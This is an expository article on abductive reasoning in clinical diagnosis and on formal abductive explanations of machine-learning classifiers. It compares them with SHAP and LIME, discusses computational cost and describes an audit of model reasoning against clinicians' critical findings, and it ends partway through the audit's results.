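# Abductive explanations in clinical decision support

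## Two things a diagnostic explanation can explain

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Many of these programs help with diagnosis. They take in the patient's recorded symptoms, signs and test results, called findings, and return one or more diagnostic hypotheses, each a disease or combination of diseases that could have caused the findings. The list of hypotheses, usually ranked, is the differential diagnosis. Philosophers call the reasoning behind such a list abduction, which means reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them. Computer scientists now also use the word for an account of which inputs determine a model's output. Both uses offer an "explanation" of a diagnosis, but the two explanations can have almost nothing in common.

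A 62-year-old woman comes to an emergency department nine days after a knee replacement. She became breathless within minutes that morning, her chest hurts when she breathes in, her pulse is fast and her left calf is swollen. The doctor's differential diagnosis might start with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that has travelled to the arteries of the lung), followed by pneumonia, a heart attack and a collapsed lung.

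A mistake in either direction can hurt her. An untreated embolism can kill within hours. The usual treatment is a drug that hinders clotting, which can cause serious bleeding in someone with a fresh surgical wound and won't treat the infection if she really has pneumonia. In *Not so elementary*, a paper on diagnostic reasoning, Sooknanan and Seemungal add a less dramatic harm, which is that unclear reasoning can put a patient through slow, expensive tests she could have avoided.

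### Deduction, induction and abduction

Suppose a scan shows a clot in one of the woman's lung arteries. Anyone with such a clot has a pulmonary embolism, so she has one. This is deduction, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Now suppose there is no scan yet, but hospital records show an embolism in 20 of the last 100 patients with her combination of findings. Estimating her chance at about one in five from that frequency alone is induction.

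A doctor reasoning abductively leans towards embolism because it explains more of the patient's symptoms and signs than pneumonia does. A clot that formed in the leg after surgery and then moved to the lung would account for the swollen calf, the sudden breathlessness, the pain and the pulse. Pneumonia would leave the calf unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes abduction from induction by this appeal to explanation. Abduction may still use frequencies, but it does not rely on them alone.

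Unlike a deductive conclusion, an abductive one can be undermined by a new true premise. The doctor learns that the surgeon operated on the left knee, that the calf has been swollen since that day, and that the woman has a fever and a shadow on her chest X-ray. Pneumonia may now be the better explanation, even though everything the doctor knew before is still true.

In practice, clinicians combine all three. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* describes a cycle in which abduction produces plausible hypotheses, deduction works out what else the clinician should find if a hypothesis is correct, and induction compares those expectations with new evidence. "Induction" here means testing a hypothesis against results, which is broader than inferring a probability from a frequency. The deductive step often takes the form given in *Creative leaps in theory*: if the patient had condition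 A, symptom X would be present; X is absent; so the doctor can rule out A. This is sound only if A always produces X. Few diseases always produce a given symptom, and many people with an embolism have normal-looking calves, so a missing symptom more often makes a diagnosis less likely than rules it out.

### Peirce and Harman

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", used it to mean forming explanatory hypotheses, a more modest task than choosing the right answer. In his pattern, someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect A. In the emergency department, C is the sudden breathlessness and A is the clot, and the doctor has reason only to suspect the clot. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that this conclusion is compatible with equally suspecting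 a rival B that would also make C unsurprising.

The pattern has a well-known gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so the doctor must have thought of the clot before the inference began. Frankfurt also rejected the reading of abduction as a filter that picks out the ideas worth testing, because endlessly many hypotheses could account for any given fact and the filter would let them all through. *Peirce on Abduction* replies that accounting for a fact is easier than explaining it satisfactorily, and that only a handful of hypotheses may do the latter.

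The modern sense of abduction comes from Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Harman held that we infer a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other, and that this inference is not warranted until we can reject the alternatives. Unlike Peirce's version, this reasoning is comparative and ends in belief rather than suspicion. Clinicians do something close to what Peirce described when they list a differential diagnosis, and they reason as Harman described when they settle on a final one.

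Harman mentioned several criteria for comparing explanations: simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how far it avoids ad hoc assumptions. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, observes that Harman did not specify what each criterion means or how much weight it should have, and that his main concern was to show that warranted generalization from observed cases is itself a kind of inference to the best explanation. Two doctors who agree on every finding and reason as Harman recommends can therefore still rank the diseases differently.

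Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation on a list may be the best of a bad lot, since nobody may have thought of the true one. Defenders of inference to the best explanation reply that people use background knowledge to include serious candidates and exclude silly ones. Peter Lipton added that the best candidate must also be good enough in its own right. This is a fair answer for an experienced physician who can say "none of these fits". It is weaker for a program that ranks a fixed set of diseases, because the program will rank some disease first even when the patient has one that the programmers left out.

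Research on AI has the same ambiguity. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, found that some studies use "abduction" to mean choosing among given hypotheses and others use it to mean generating new ones. The survey's definition includes both, as a stage of generating hypotheses and a stage of selecting the best one. A high score for picking the right disease from a list is therefore no evidence that a model would have thought of the disease without the list.

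### Explaining the patient and explaining the model

Suppose the hospital runs a model that reads the woman's record and returns "pulmonary embolism". Someone who asks why might want to know why she has these findings, or why the model gave this output. The answer to the first question is a disease, in this case a clot blocking blood flow in her lung. The answer to the second is a fact about the model, such as which entries in the record its output depended on.

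Doctors need an explanation of a patient's illness to treat her. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026), a review of philosophical work on medical explanation, reports the view that people expect medical explanations to be causal because therapy depends on knowing where an intervention would change the outcome. Most explanation software explains the model instead. *Explainable AI* (2024) used participants' feedback to define explainable AI in health as a tool that gives a user insight into a model's function and the reason for a particular output. The definition does not mention the disease or its causes. *Explainable AI in healthcare* identifies the same mismatch, noting that the methods provide information about how models make predictions, while for many of the people concerned a relevant explanation is a causal one.

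An explanation of a model's output can be very different from an explanation of a patient's symptoms. *Risk Prediction of Cardiovascular Events by Exploration of Molecular Data* recounts a case in which researchers trained a model to identify COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but it recognized infected patients by their shoulder regions, because staff had positioned patients in a consistent way for the image. The shoulders explain the model's output but not why a patient is coughing, and a hospital that positions its patients differently would have reason not to buy the product if it knew about them. A viral infection that has inflamed the lungs may explain the cough, but it is a false account of how the model identified the disease.

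The word "abductive" is used for both kinds of explanation. An abduction problem has a background theory, some observations and a set of possible hypotheses. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied this logical form in a new way. The theory is the model, written as logical constraints, the observation is the model's output, and the hypotheses are the values of the input features. The result is a formal abductive explanation, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output and from which no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

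For example, a toy program might return "embolism" whenever a record shows recent surgery and a fast pulse, or a swollen calf and breathlessness. The woman has all four. Recent surgery and a fast pulse form one formal abductive explanation, because together they guarantee the output whatever else the record contains, and neither does so alone. The swollen calf and breathlessness form another. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values, if allowed to change, could change the model's output. Recent surgery and the swollen calf form such a set, because changing both means neither rule is met, while changing only one leaves the other rule satisfied.

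Set beside an ordinary diagnosis, the formal version turns the findings from the thing that needs explaining into the thing that explains.

| | Diagnosis | Formal abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The patient's findings | The model's output |
| What explains it | A disease, or a combination of diseases | Some of the patient's recorded feature values |
| What links the two | Medical knowledge about causes | The model, in the form of logical constraints |
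| Effect of a new fact about the patient | May overturn the explanation | None, while the model and the listed values stay the same |

The formal version's guarantee is therefore deductive, and much stronger than anything a doctor can offer about a disease, but it covers only the toy program's output. A fast pulse helps determine that output, though in the woman's body it is an effect of the clot. The explanation would be just as valid if the program were wrong and she had pneumonia.

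One way to connect the two is to ask whether a model relies on the findings that doctors consider decisive. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) call a finding or combination of findings a critical property if clinicians treat it as sufficient for a diagnosis. The visible clot on the scan would be one. They note that a model can correctly diagnose a patient with a critical property while relying on correlations that have no clinical meaning.

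### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation shows what produced the model's output. An image that highlights the shoulders is a faithful explanation of the COVID-19 model, even though it is useless to a lung specialist.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a competent reader, whether or not it is faithful. Most radiologists would find a paragraph about inflamed lungs plausible, even if the model had based its output only on the shoulders.

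In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that doctors' approval of an explanation cannot count as evidence of its faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They do not accept better decisions as proof either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because meaningful words accompany correct outputs, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Such a system would have some practical value. The danger is a convincing explanation that comes with a wrong output, which Mattioli and Pelillo connect with misplaced confidence. It could feed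 automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions.

*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) presents DiagramNet, a neural network that predicts heart disease from recorded heart sounds. It is designed so that its way of working is itself a medical explanation, and a single answer serves for both questions. For each possible diagnosis, DiagramNet generates a hypothesis about the shape of the murmur, measures how well that shape fits the recording and uses the best fit in its prediction. It predicted better than the baseline models, and medical students preferred its diagrams to heat maps. Jacovi and Goldberg would count the students' preference as evidence of plausibility only, and would want a separate test before believing that any design is faithful by construction.

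Explanations can also be drawn from a medical knowledge graph, a database in which typed links such as "disease causes symptom" connect medical concepts. In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) turn the results of a program that reasons over such a graph into explicit traces, which lead from the patient's findings through the stored knowledge to a conclusion. They check whether the traces are complete and agree with the program's own data, but a trace can pass all of these checks and still end at the wrong disease.

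How much can be explained about a model also depends on the kind of model. A classifier on tabular data takes a row with fixed columns, such as age, pulse and calf swelling, and returns one label from a fixed list. If the model can be translated into constraints that a solver can handle, the method of Ignatiev and colleagues can prove what happens to the label when the pulse stays the same and everything else varies. A language model takes in free text, where the same calf may appear as "left leg bigger than right" or "unilateral oedema", so there is no list of features to hold fixed, and its output is also text. It can also write an explanation on request, often a good account of the disease, but that explanation is another output, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached the diagnosis. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language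 models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to test faithfulness through proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

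## Finding the smallest set of findings that fixes a model's output

A toy model for heart attacks shows how a solver can prove which findings were enough to produce a classifier's output. The model returns "positive" if the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) shows ST elevation, a raised stretch of the trace that often means a blocked coronary artery. It also returns "positive" if the patient has chest pain together with raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the whole model is:

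positive = ST elevation ∨ (raised troponin ∧ chest pain)

The record has a fourth feature, whether the patient is over 65, which the model does not use. A 70-year-old man arrives with ST elevation, raised troponin and chest pain, and the model returns "positive".

### The definition

Number the features from 1 to m, write the patient's values as v = (v₁, …, vₘ), and let κ be the function that turns a record into an output, so that κ(v) = c. A set X of features is a formal abductive explanation if it is sufficient and minimal. It is sufficient if this holds:

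for every possible record x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

A sufficient set X is minimal if no proper subset of X is sufficient. Without this requirement, the man's complete record would always count as an explanation, because it is always sufficient for his own output. ST elevation and age over 65 are together sufficient but not minimal, because ST elevation alone is sufficient.

The model's output for the man has two formal abductive explanations, {ST elevation} and {troponin, chest pain}. Both are minimal, because neither would still fix the output if any finding were removed, but {ST elevation} is the smallest. Finding a smallest explanation usually takes much more computing time than finding a minimal one.

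In logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true whenever they all hold. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any condition is removed. A formal abductive explanation is a prime implicant whose conditions the patient meets. The toy formula has two prime implicants, one for each way to reach "positive". A woman with ST elevation and raised troponin but no chest pain meets only one of them, so {ST elevation} is her only explanation. Shih, Choi and Darwiche arrived at the same idea in 2018 and called it a PI-explanation, for "prime implicant".

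Ignatiev and colleagues derived the idea of a minimal set of findings from abduction, treating the model as the theory F, its output as the observation E and some of the patient's values as the hypotheses S. To explain E, S must be consistent with F, and F and S together must entail E. S is always consistent with F here because its values come from a record that the model has just processed, so only the entailment needs checking. A minimal S that meets this condition is a prime implicant of "F implies E", so methods for computing prime implicants can also compute these explanations.

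### Freeing one finding at a time

The standard algorithm works by deletion:

1. Fix every feature at the patient's value.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value.
3. Have a solver look for a record that agrees with all the features still fixed but gets a different output.
4. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If it proves that there is none, leave the feature free.
5. Go on until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

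Here is a run on the man's record that begins with ST elevation.

| Finding freed | Findings still fixed | A record that gets "negative" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST elevation | Troponin, chest pain, over 65 | None exists | Stays free |
| Troponin | Chest pain, over 65 | No ST elevation, normal troponin | Fixed again |
| Chest pain | Troponin, over 65 | No ST elevation, no chest pain | Fixed again |
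| Over 65 | Troponin, chest pain | None exists | Stays free |

In this model, the result is {troponin, chest pain} only when ST elevation is tested before both of those findings. If age is tested first, then troponin, then chest pain, all three can be left free because ST elevation still guarantees the output. When ST elevation is tested last, the solver finds that freeing it would allow a record with no findings, which could change the output. ST elevation therefore stays fixed, and the result is {ST elevation}.

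One pass through the features is enough. Freeing more features only adds to the records the solver can search, so a feature that was needed early in the pass is still needed at the end. A record with m features therefore takes m solver calls.

The order of deletion can determine whether the explanation makes sense to a user. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten digits apart, then tried deleting pixels from the explanation in order from top left to bottom right. The resulting explanations kept only pixels near the bottom of each image. They call these explanations perfectly correct logically but concede that they give a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels far from the centre gave better explanations. A clinical version would also need a deletion order, such as starting with the findings that doctors trust least,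 and a justification for it.

The model has to be written as constraints for the solver, which is easy for the toy formula but harder for a neural network. A common type of artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues write the sum as y − s, where neither number can be negative and y is the neuron's output, and add an on/off switch that forces one of them to zero. If the sum is −2, for example, y is 0 and s is 2, so the neuron outputs 0. The solver then searches over the settings of all the switches, one for each neuron, which makes large networks difficult.

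### What would have to change

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of findings that could change the model's output if their values changed. Formally, it is a minimal set Y for which some record x agrees with the patient on every feature outside Y and has κ(x) ≠ c. The man's output would become negative only if ST elevation and either troponin or chest pain changed, so his contrastive explanations are {ST elevation, troponin} and {ST elevation, chest pain}.

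This is useful when a doctor doubts a test result. Kidney disease can raise troponin in someone who isn't having a heart attack. Since {troponin} is not a contrastive explanation on its own, the model would have returned "positive" for this man whatever his troponin was, so repeating the test won't change the output.

The abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other, because each list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Here the contrastive explanations are {ST elevation, troponin} and {ST elevation, chest pain}. Their only minimal hitting sets are {ST elevation} and {troponin, chest pain}, which are the abductive explanations. The minimal hitting sets of these two are in turn the contrastive explanations.

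Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, built on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults in systems. They proved that, for every model and every record, a set of features is sufficient to fix the output exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. If an abductive explanation X and a contrastive explanation Y had no feature in common, changing only the features in Y could change the output while everything in X stayed fixed. This is impossible, because X is sufficient to fix the output. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient, some record agrees with the patient on that set and gets a different output. The features on which the two records differ must include a contrastive explanation, and none of those features are in the set, which contradicts the assumption.

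A program can list all the explanations of an output, rather than stopping at whichever one the deletion order produced. A complete list shows which features are irrelevant. Age over 65 appears in none of the man's explanations, so it played no part in guaranteeing his result.

### SHAP and LIME

Most explanation software in use instead gives each feature a score. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, using its weights as the scores. LIME works with any model because it needs only the outputs, but the linear model may be wrong about records it didn't sample.

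SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let φ(S) be the model's average output, counting "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, over all records that agree with the patient on the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is:

Sv(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that excludes feature i. If the patient's features are fixed one at a time, the sum is the change in the average output when feature i is fixed, averaged over all possible orders.

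If every combination of values in the toy model is equally likely, five in eight records are positive. The man's output is 1, which is 3/8 above that average, and the scores divide this difference among the inputs. ST elevation receives 5/24, troponin and chest pain receive 2/24 each, and age receives nothing. These scores match the formal explanations on which findings matter, and they also rank the findings.

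Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that Shapley values and abductive explanations can disagree about which features matter. One of their examples has three yes/no features and the rule (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), where ¬ means "not". In a clinical version, x₁ might record that the laboratory used its new troponin test, x₂ that the new result was raised and x₃ that the old result was raised. The output follows the new result if the laboratory used the new test, and the old result otherwise. For a patient with the new test, a normal new result and a raised old result left over in the record, the output is negative and the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}. The old result is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8 because the formula averages over records in which the laboratory used the old test.

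In that example, the irrelevant feature at least has the score closest to zero. Huang and Marques-Silva also found cases where a relevant feature scored exactly zero, and others where irrelevant features ranked well above relevant ones. Approximation error didn't cause these results, because they computed the values exactly, from Boolean functions small enough to write out as truth tables. A separate problem is that the SHAP software's ranking of features almost never matched the ranking from exact Shapley values in their experiments.

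Defenders of attribution can reasonably reply that importance and sufficiency are different things. A Shapley value measures how knowing a feature shifts the average output, and in the laboratory example the old result does shift it for anyone who doesn't yet know which test the laboratory used. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that some explainers are meant to rank features by importance, not to select a sufficient set. The scores also contain information that formal explanations lack, such as that ST elevation counts for more than troponin. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues reported a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's output, which suggests some common ground between the two approaches.

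This answer is a better defense of the mathematics than of the way the scores are usually read. A doctor who sees a bar chart for one patient will probably take a tall bar to mean that the finding influenced this patient's result, and the counterexamples undermine that reading. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative score, calculated from the full list of abductive explanations, that gives zero to all the irrelevant features and no others. They accept that it will be hard to compute for complex models.

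Some heuristic tools do return sets of features, so they can be compared directly with the provable method. Anchors and SIS both sample records to find a set that is nearly sufficient, but they don't prove that it is. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tested sets from both tools on three image datasets, allowing only slight changes to the pixels outside each set. At most 25% of either tool's sets were sufficient, and on one dataset none of SIS's were. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the provable method took between two minutes and nearly three hours. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example of an applicant who is declined a bank loan and receives an insufficient explanation, one that is equally consistent with approval.

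### What the guarantee costs

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how long it takes to find the smallest set of findings that fixes the output of a neural network with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Three of their medical datasets are representative. The times are averages per patient.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal explanation | Time | Smallest explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
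| Heart disease | 13 | 8.13 features | 0.15 s | 7.09 features | 1.01 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 features | 0.06 s | 9.39 features | 2.89 s |
| Back pain | 32 | 19.28 features | 0.85 s | Not completed | – |

The smallest explanations are only slightly shorter than those found by deletion, and they take far more computation to find. Deletion takes one solver call for each feature, but the search for a smallest set can take exponentially many. The search algorithm uses hitting sets. At each step it picks the smallest set that includes at least one finding that differs in each counterexample found so far. The solver tests this set, and if the test fails, the algorithm adds a new counterexample. For the man with chest pain, it might first try {troponin}. If the solver finds a patient with the same troponin finding but no ST elevation or chest pain who gets a different output, the algorithm might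 try {ST elevation} next. The general problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theorists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems that solvers usually handle. The program could not process the whole back pain dataset within its 30-minute limit.

For a neural network, each solver call has to solve an NP-complete problem, so the time can grow steeply with the size of the network. The networks in the digit experiments had 784 input pixels and only 15 or 20 hidden neurons, yet finding a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds, and no smallest explanation was found within an hour.

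Explanations are much easier to compute for other models. Marques-Silva lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among those for which finding one explanation takes only polynomial time. Explanations are useful even for decision trees, which anyone can read, because the path from the root to the answer often includes tests that made no difference. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, trained a tree on census data. Its paths involved 10.7 features on average, of which fewer than seven were needed to guarantee the output.

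The length of an explanation may bother clinicians more than the time it takes to compute. In the heart disease data, the explanation for a typical patient needs eight of the 13 values, and for some patients the program could not drop any. A doctor who asks why the model predicted heart disease and gets the whole record back learns that any of those values might have mattered, but not much that helps them care for the patient.

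Some of that length arises because the definition covers every combination of feature values, including those that no patient could have. Suppose a different model returns "positive" only if the hospital recorded an ECG and the ECG shows ST elevation. The formal explanation must list both features, because the definition allows ST elevation without a recorded ECG. The problem is worse for contrastive explanations. {ECG recorded} counts as one, so the software would show a doctor that the output could have been different if there had been no ECG but the ST elevation had remained.

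### Shorter explanations

One remedy is to give the solver background knowledge as constraints that rule out impossible records, as in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022). The guarantee then covers only the records that satisfy those constraints. With the rule "ST elevation implies a recorded ECG", {ST elevation} becomes sufficient by itself and the absurd contrastive explanation disappears. Adding constraints cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, because it only removes potential counterexamples.

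Yu and colleagues extract such rules automatically from the training data and keep only those with no exceptions in it. In a census dataset, the rule "husband implies married" lets them drop marital status from a four-feature explanation. A rule with no exceptions in one hospital's records may still be false, and the guarantee then fails for patients who are exceptions to it. Their method therefore reports which rules each explanation used, so that a person can reject any bad rules.

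Yu and colleagues show that background knowledge may also significantly improve the estimated correctness of SHAP, LIME and Anchors, because the solver can then ignore impossible records. Some of the errors that had been found in these tools using formal methods therefore involved only patients who could not exist.

Another remedy gives up certainty. Izza and colleagues call a set of features a probabilistic abductive explanation if fixing it makes the output at least δ likely:

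Pr( κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ

In the heart attack model, raised troponin alone makes "positive" 75% likely when all feature combinations count equally, so {troponin} would pass at δ = 0.75 and fail at 0.95. Finding the smallest set that passes a given δ is even harder in general than finding the smallest ordinary explanation. Izza and colleagues therefore settle for sets that fail if any single feature is removed. Such a set may still contain a smaller one that passes, because removing a second feature can push the probability back up. This rarely happened with their decision trees.

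Relaxing the guarantee shortens some explanations much more than others. On a dataset of mushrooms, naive Bayes explanations averaged 10.7 features with a full guarantee. With δ at 0.95 and a target of seven features, the average fell to 5.1, with computation taking under two seconds. For a decision tree for skin diseases, the same threshold reduced the average only from 4.4 features to 4.1. Izza and colleagues treat every combination of values as equally likely, so "95%" means 95% of conceivable records, many of them rare or impossible, rather than 95% of the patients who come to a clinic.

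### Larger networks

Two recent methods aim to reduce computing time, and both begin by weakening the guarantee. In the original definition, a free feature may take any value. Bassan and colleagues let it move only a small distance from its actual value. For handwritten digits, that distance was 0.01, or about one per cent of the range from black to white. A sufficient set then guarantees the output only against slight changes to the other pixels. The size of the explanation depends heavily on the distance allowed, so an explanation may be short because its guarantee is weak. Explanations averaged 219 pixels when the method allowed changes of 0.012, and 59 pixels when it allowed 0.007.

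One method replaces the network with a smaller one, made by merging neurons that behave alike. The small network returns a range for each class's score, and the range always includes the true value. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class, the set of features being tested is sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the program looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the counterexample holds there, the feature being considered for removal must stay in the explanation. Otherwise the small network was too crude, so the program restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. This method cut the average time, compared with running the solver on the full network, by 41% on handwritten digits, 36% on small photographs of objects and 56% on traffic signs. An explanation for traffic signs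 still took 10,235 seconds.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) try to free features (let their values vary) in batches rather than test them one by one. Features that can be freed individually cannot always be freed together. In the heart attack model, either ST elevation or troponin can vary if everything else stays fixed, but freeing both allows a record that the model classifies as negative. FAME therefore computes an upper limit on how much each feature could push the output towards another class, and frees a batch of features when the sum of their limits is too small to change the result. The limits are cautious, so the remaining set is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. An exact method, VERIX+, can then trim it to a minimal one.

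The table compares VERIX+ alone with VERIX+ after a start from FAME, on fully connected and convolutional networks.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | With FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

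The gains are uneven, and on one network the explanations got larger. Boumazouza and colleagues also report a 25-fold speedup, from 185 seconds to 7.4, on the convolutional network for traffic signs, but this is for the set FAME produces before it is proved minimal.

Boumazouza and colleagues' hardest test was ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers that classifies images of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on every image it processed, and its main stage took about 32 minutes and freed 476 pixels on average. The reported average for the complete procedure is lower, at 241 freed pixels, which leaves more than three quarters of the image in the explanation.

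Large language models are far beyond this range. They have billions of weights, whereas the largest layer of ResNet-2B has about 100,000. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that the verification tools all these methods depend on are still limited for state-of-the-art models. Their one experiment with language used a small classifier of medical text, and the new method took 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.71 for the old. That test disturbed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence, so the explanation picked out some of those numbers rather than words a doctor could read.

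Even with faster solvers, the definition needs a fixed list of features and a clear test of whether two outputs are the same. Two differential diagnoses can name the same diseases in different words or in a different order, and someone would have to decide which of those differences count. A hospital can delete "left calf swollen" from a note and run the language model again to see whether pulmonary embolism is still at the top of the list, which is a sensible experiment but only shows what the model does with the notes the hospital tried.

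## Testing a classifier's reasons against the symptoms clinicians treat as decisive

A formal abductive explanation identifies findings that are provably enough to fix a model's output, but a doctor might not accept them as reasons for the diagnosis. Sonna and Grastien devised a way to compare these findings with a critical property, meaning findings that clinicians treat as sufficient for a diagnosis. They call any patient who has the property a critical case and check whether the model's explanations for that patient contain it.

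### A strict test and a relaxed one

Under the strict test, the model's diagnosis of a critical case is aligned with clinical reasoning if the output is positive and every formal abductive explanation contains the critical property. The relaxed test also requires a positive output, but only at least one explanation must contain the property.

Suppose cardiologists treat ST elevation as the critical property for the toy heart attack model. The model's output for the 70-year-old man has two explanations, {ST elevation} and {troponin, chest pain}. The model fails the strict test on him because the second explanation leaves out ST elevation, but passes the relaxed test because the first includes it. The woman with ST elevation and raised troponin but no chest pain has only one explanation, {ST elevation}, so the model passes both tests on her. The model fails the strict test on the man only because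 he also has chest pain, which is further evidence of a heart attack.

Other models would give the same man the same output for different reasons.

| The model returns "positive" for | Explanations of the man's output | Strict test | Relaxed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST elevation, or troponin with chest pain | {ST elevation}, {troponin, chest pain} | Fails | Passes |
| ST elevation, or age over 65 | {ST elevation}, {over 65} | Fails | Passes |
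| Raised troponin | {troponin} | Fails | Fails |
| ST elevation with age over 65 | {ST elevation, over 65} | Passes | Passes |

The model in the last row passes both tests but would miss a heart attack in a 50-year-old with ST elevation. An explanation can contain the critical property and still depend on something else that clinicians consider unnecessary.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) studies more general questions related to both tests, namely whether a feature occurs in every explanation (necessity) and whether it occurs in at least one (relevancy). The strict test requires each finding in the critical property to be necessary. This is simple to check with a solver, which keeps everything else in the record fixed, lets the one finding vary, and searches for a record with a different output. If one exists, every explanation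 must include that finding. A property made up of three findings therefore takes three solver calls.

The relaxed test is stricter than relevancy when the property has several findings, because all of them must appear in the same explanation. Suppose cardiologists required ST elevation and chest pain together. In the original toy model, each finding appears in one of the man's explanations, but neither explanation contains both, so the model fails even the relaxed test.

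### The audit

Sonna and Grastien's audit goes through the critical cases one by one:

1. Run the model on the patient's record. If the output is negative, the case is misaligned because the model got it wrong.
2. If the output is positive, look for an explanation that leaves out the critical property. If there is one, the case is misaligned because the model could have reached the right output from other evidence.
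3. If there is no such explanation, the case is aligned.

An accuracy score would catch only the wrong outputs.

To search for an explanation without the critical property, a variant of the deletion algorithm frees the whole property first and then tries to free the remaining findings one at a time. For the man, this is the deletion run that begins with ST elevation and ends with {troponin, chest pain}, so his case is misaligned. For the woman, freeing ST elevation alone allows a "negative" record, so the search stops and her case is aligned.

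Sonna and Grastien's algorithm, as printed, contains a mistake. Its tests check whether some record that matches the fixed findings gets the same output as the patient, and the patient's own record always does. The algorithm would therefore put back every finding it tried to remove, and return the full record minus the critical property as an "explanation" for every patient. Every critical case with a positive output would count as misaligned.

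The solver must instead look for a record with a different output, as in ordinary deletion. If it finds one when only the critical property is free, the other findings are not sufficient and the search should end. If it finds one later, the algorithm should return the finding it just freed to its fixed value. Sonna and Grastien report many aligned cases, so the program they ran probably did not follow the printed steps.

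Even with that correction, the audit is more lenient than the strict test when a property has several findings. It frees them all together, so it detects only explanations that avoid every one of them. For the property of ST elevation with chest pain, freeing both findings allows a "negative" record for the man, so the audit counts him as aligned even though the model fails both the strict and the relaxed test on him. Freeing the findings separately would fix this.

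### What the audit found

Sonna and Grastien used three public datasets. The first has measurements of cell nuclei in images of needle samples from breast tumours. The second describes heart patients in Cleveland, and the third is a mental health survey of technology workers. They turned the measurements into yes/no features and searched the training data for combinations that always came with a positive label.

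| | Breast tumours | Heart disease | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 569 | 303 | 1,242 |
| Records counted as positive | 357 | 165 | 553 |
| Critical property, as described | Few dents in the outline of the nuclei, even texture | Woman, typical angina, no major vessels coloured on fluoroscopy | A combination of five answers |
| Critical cases | 180 | 37 | 16 |

They planned to compare three classifiers on each dataset: a single-layer neural network, logistic regression, and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They did not run the alignment audit on the mental health data, because 16 cases were too few.

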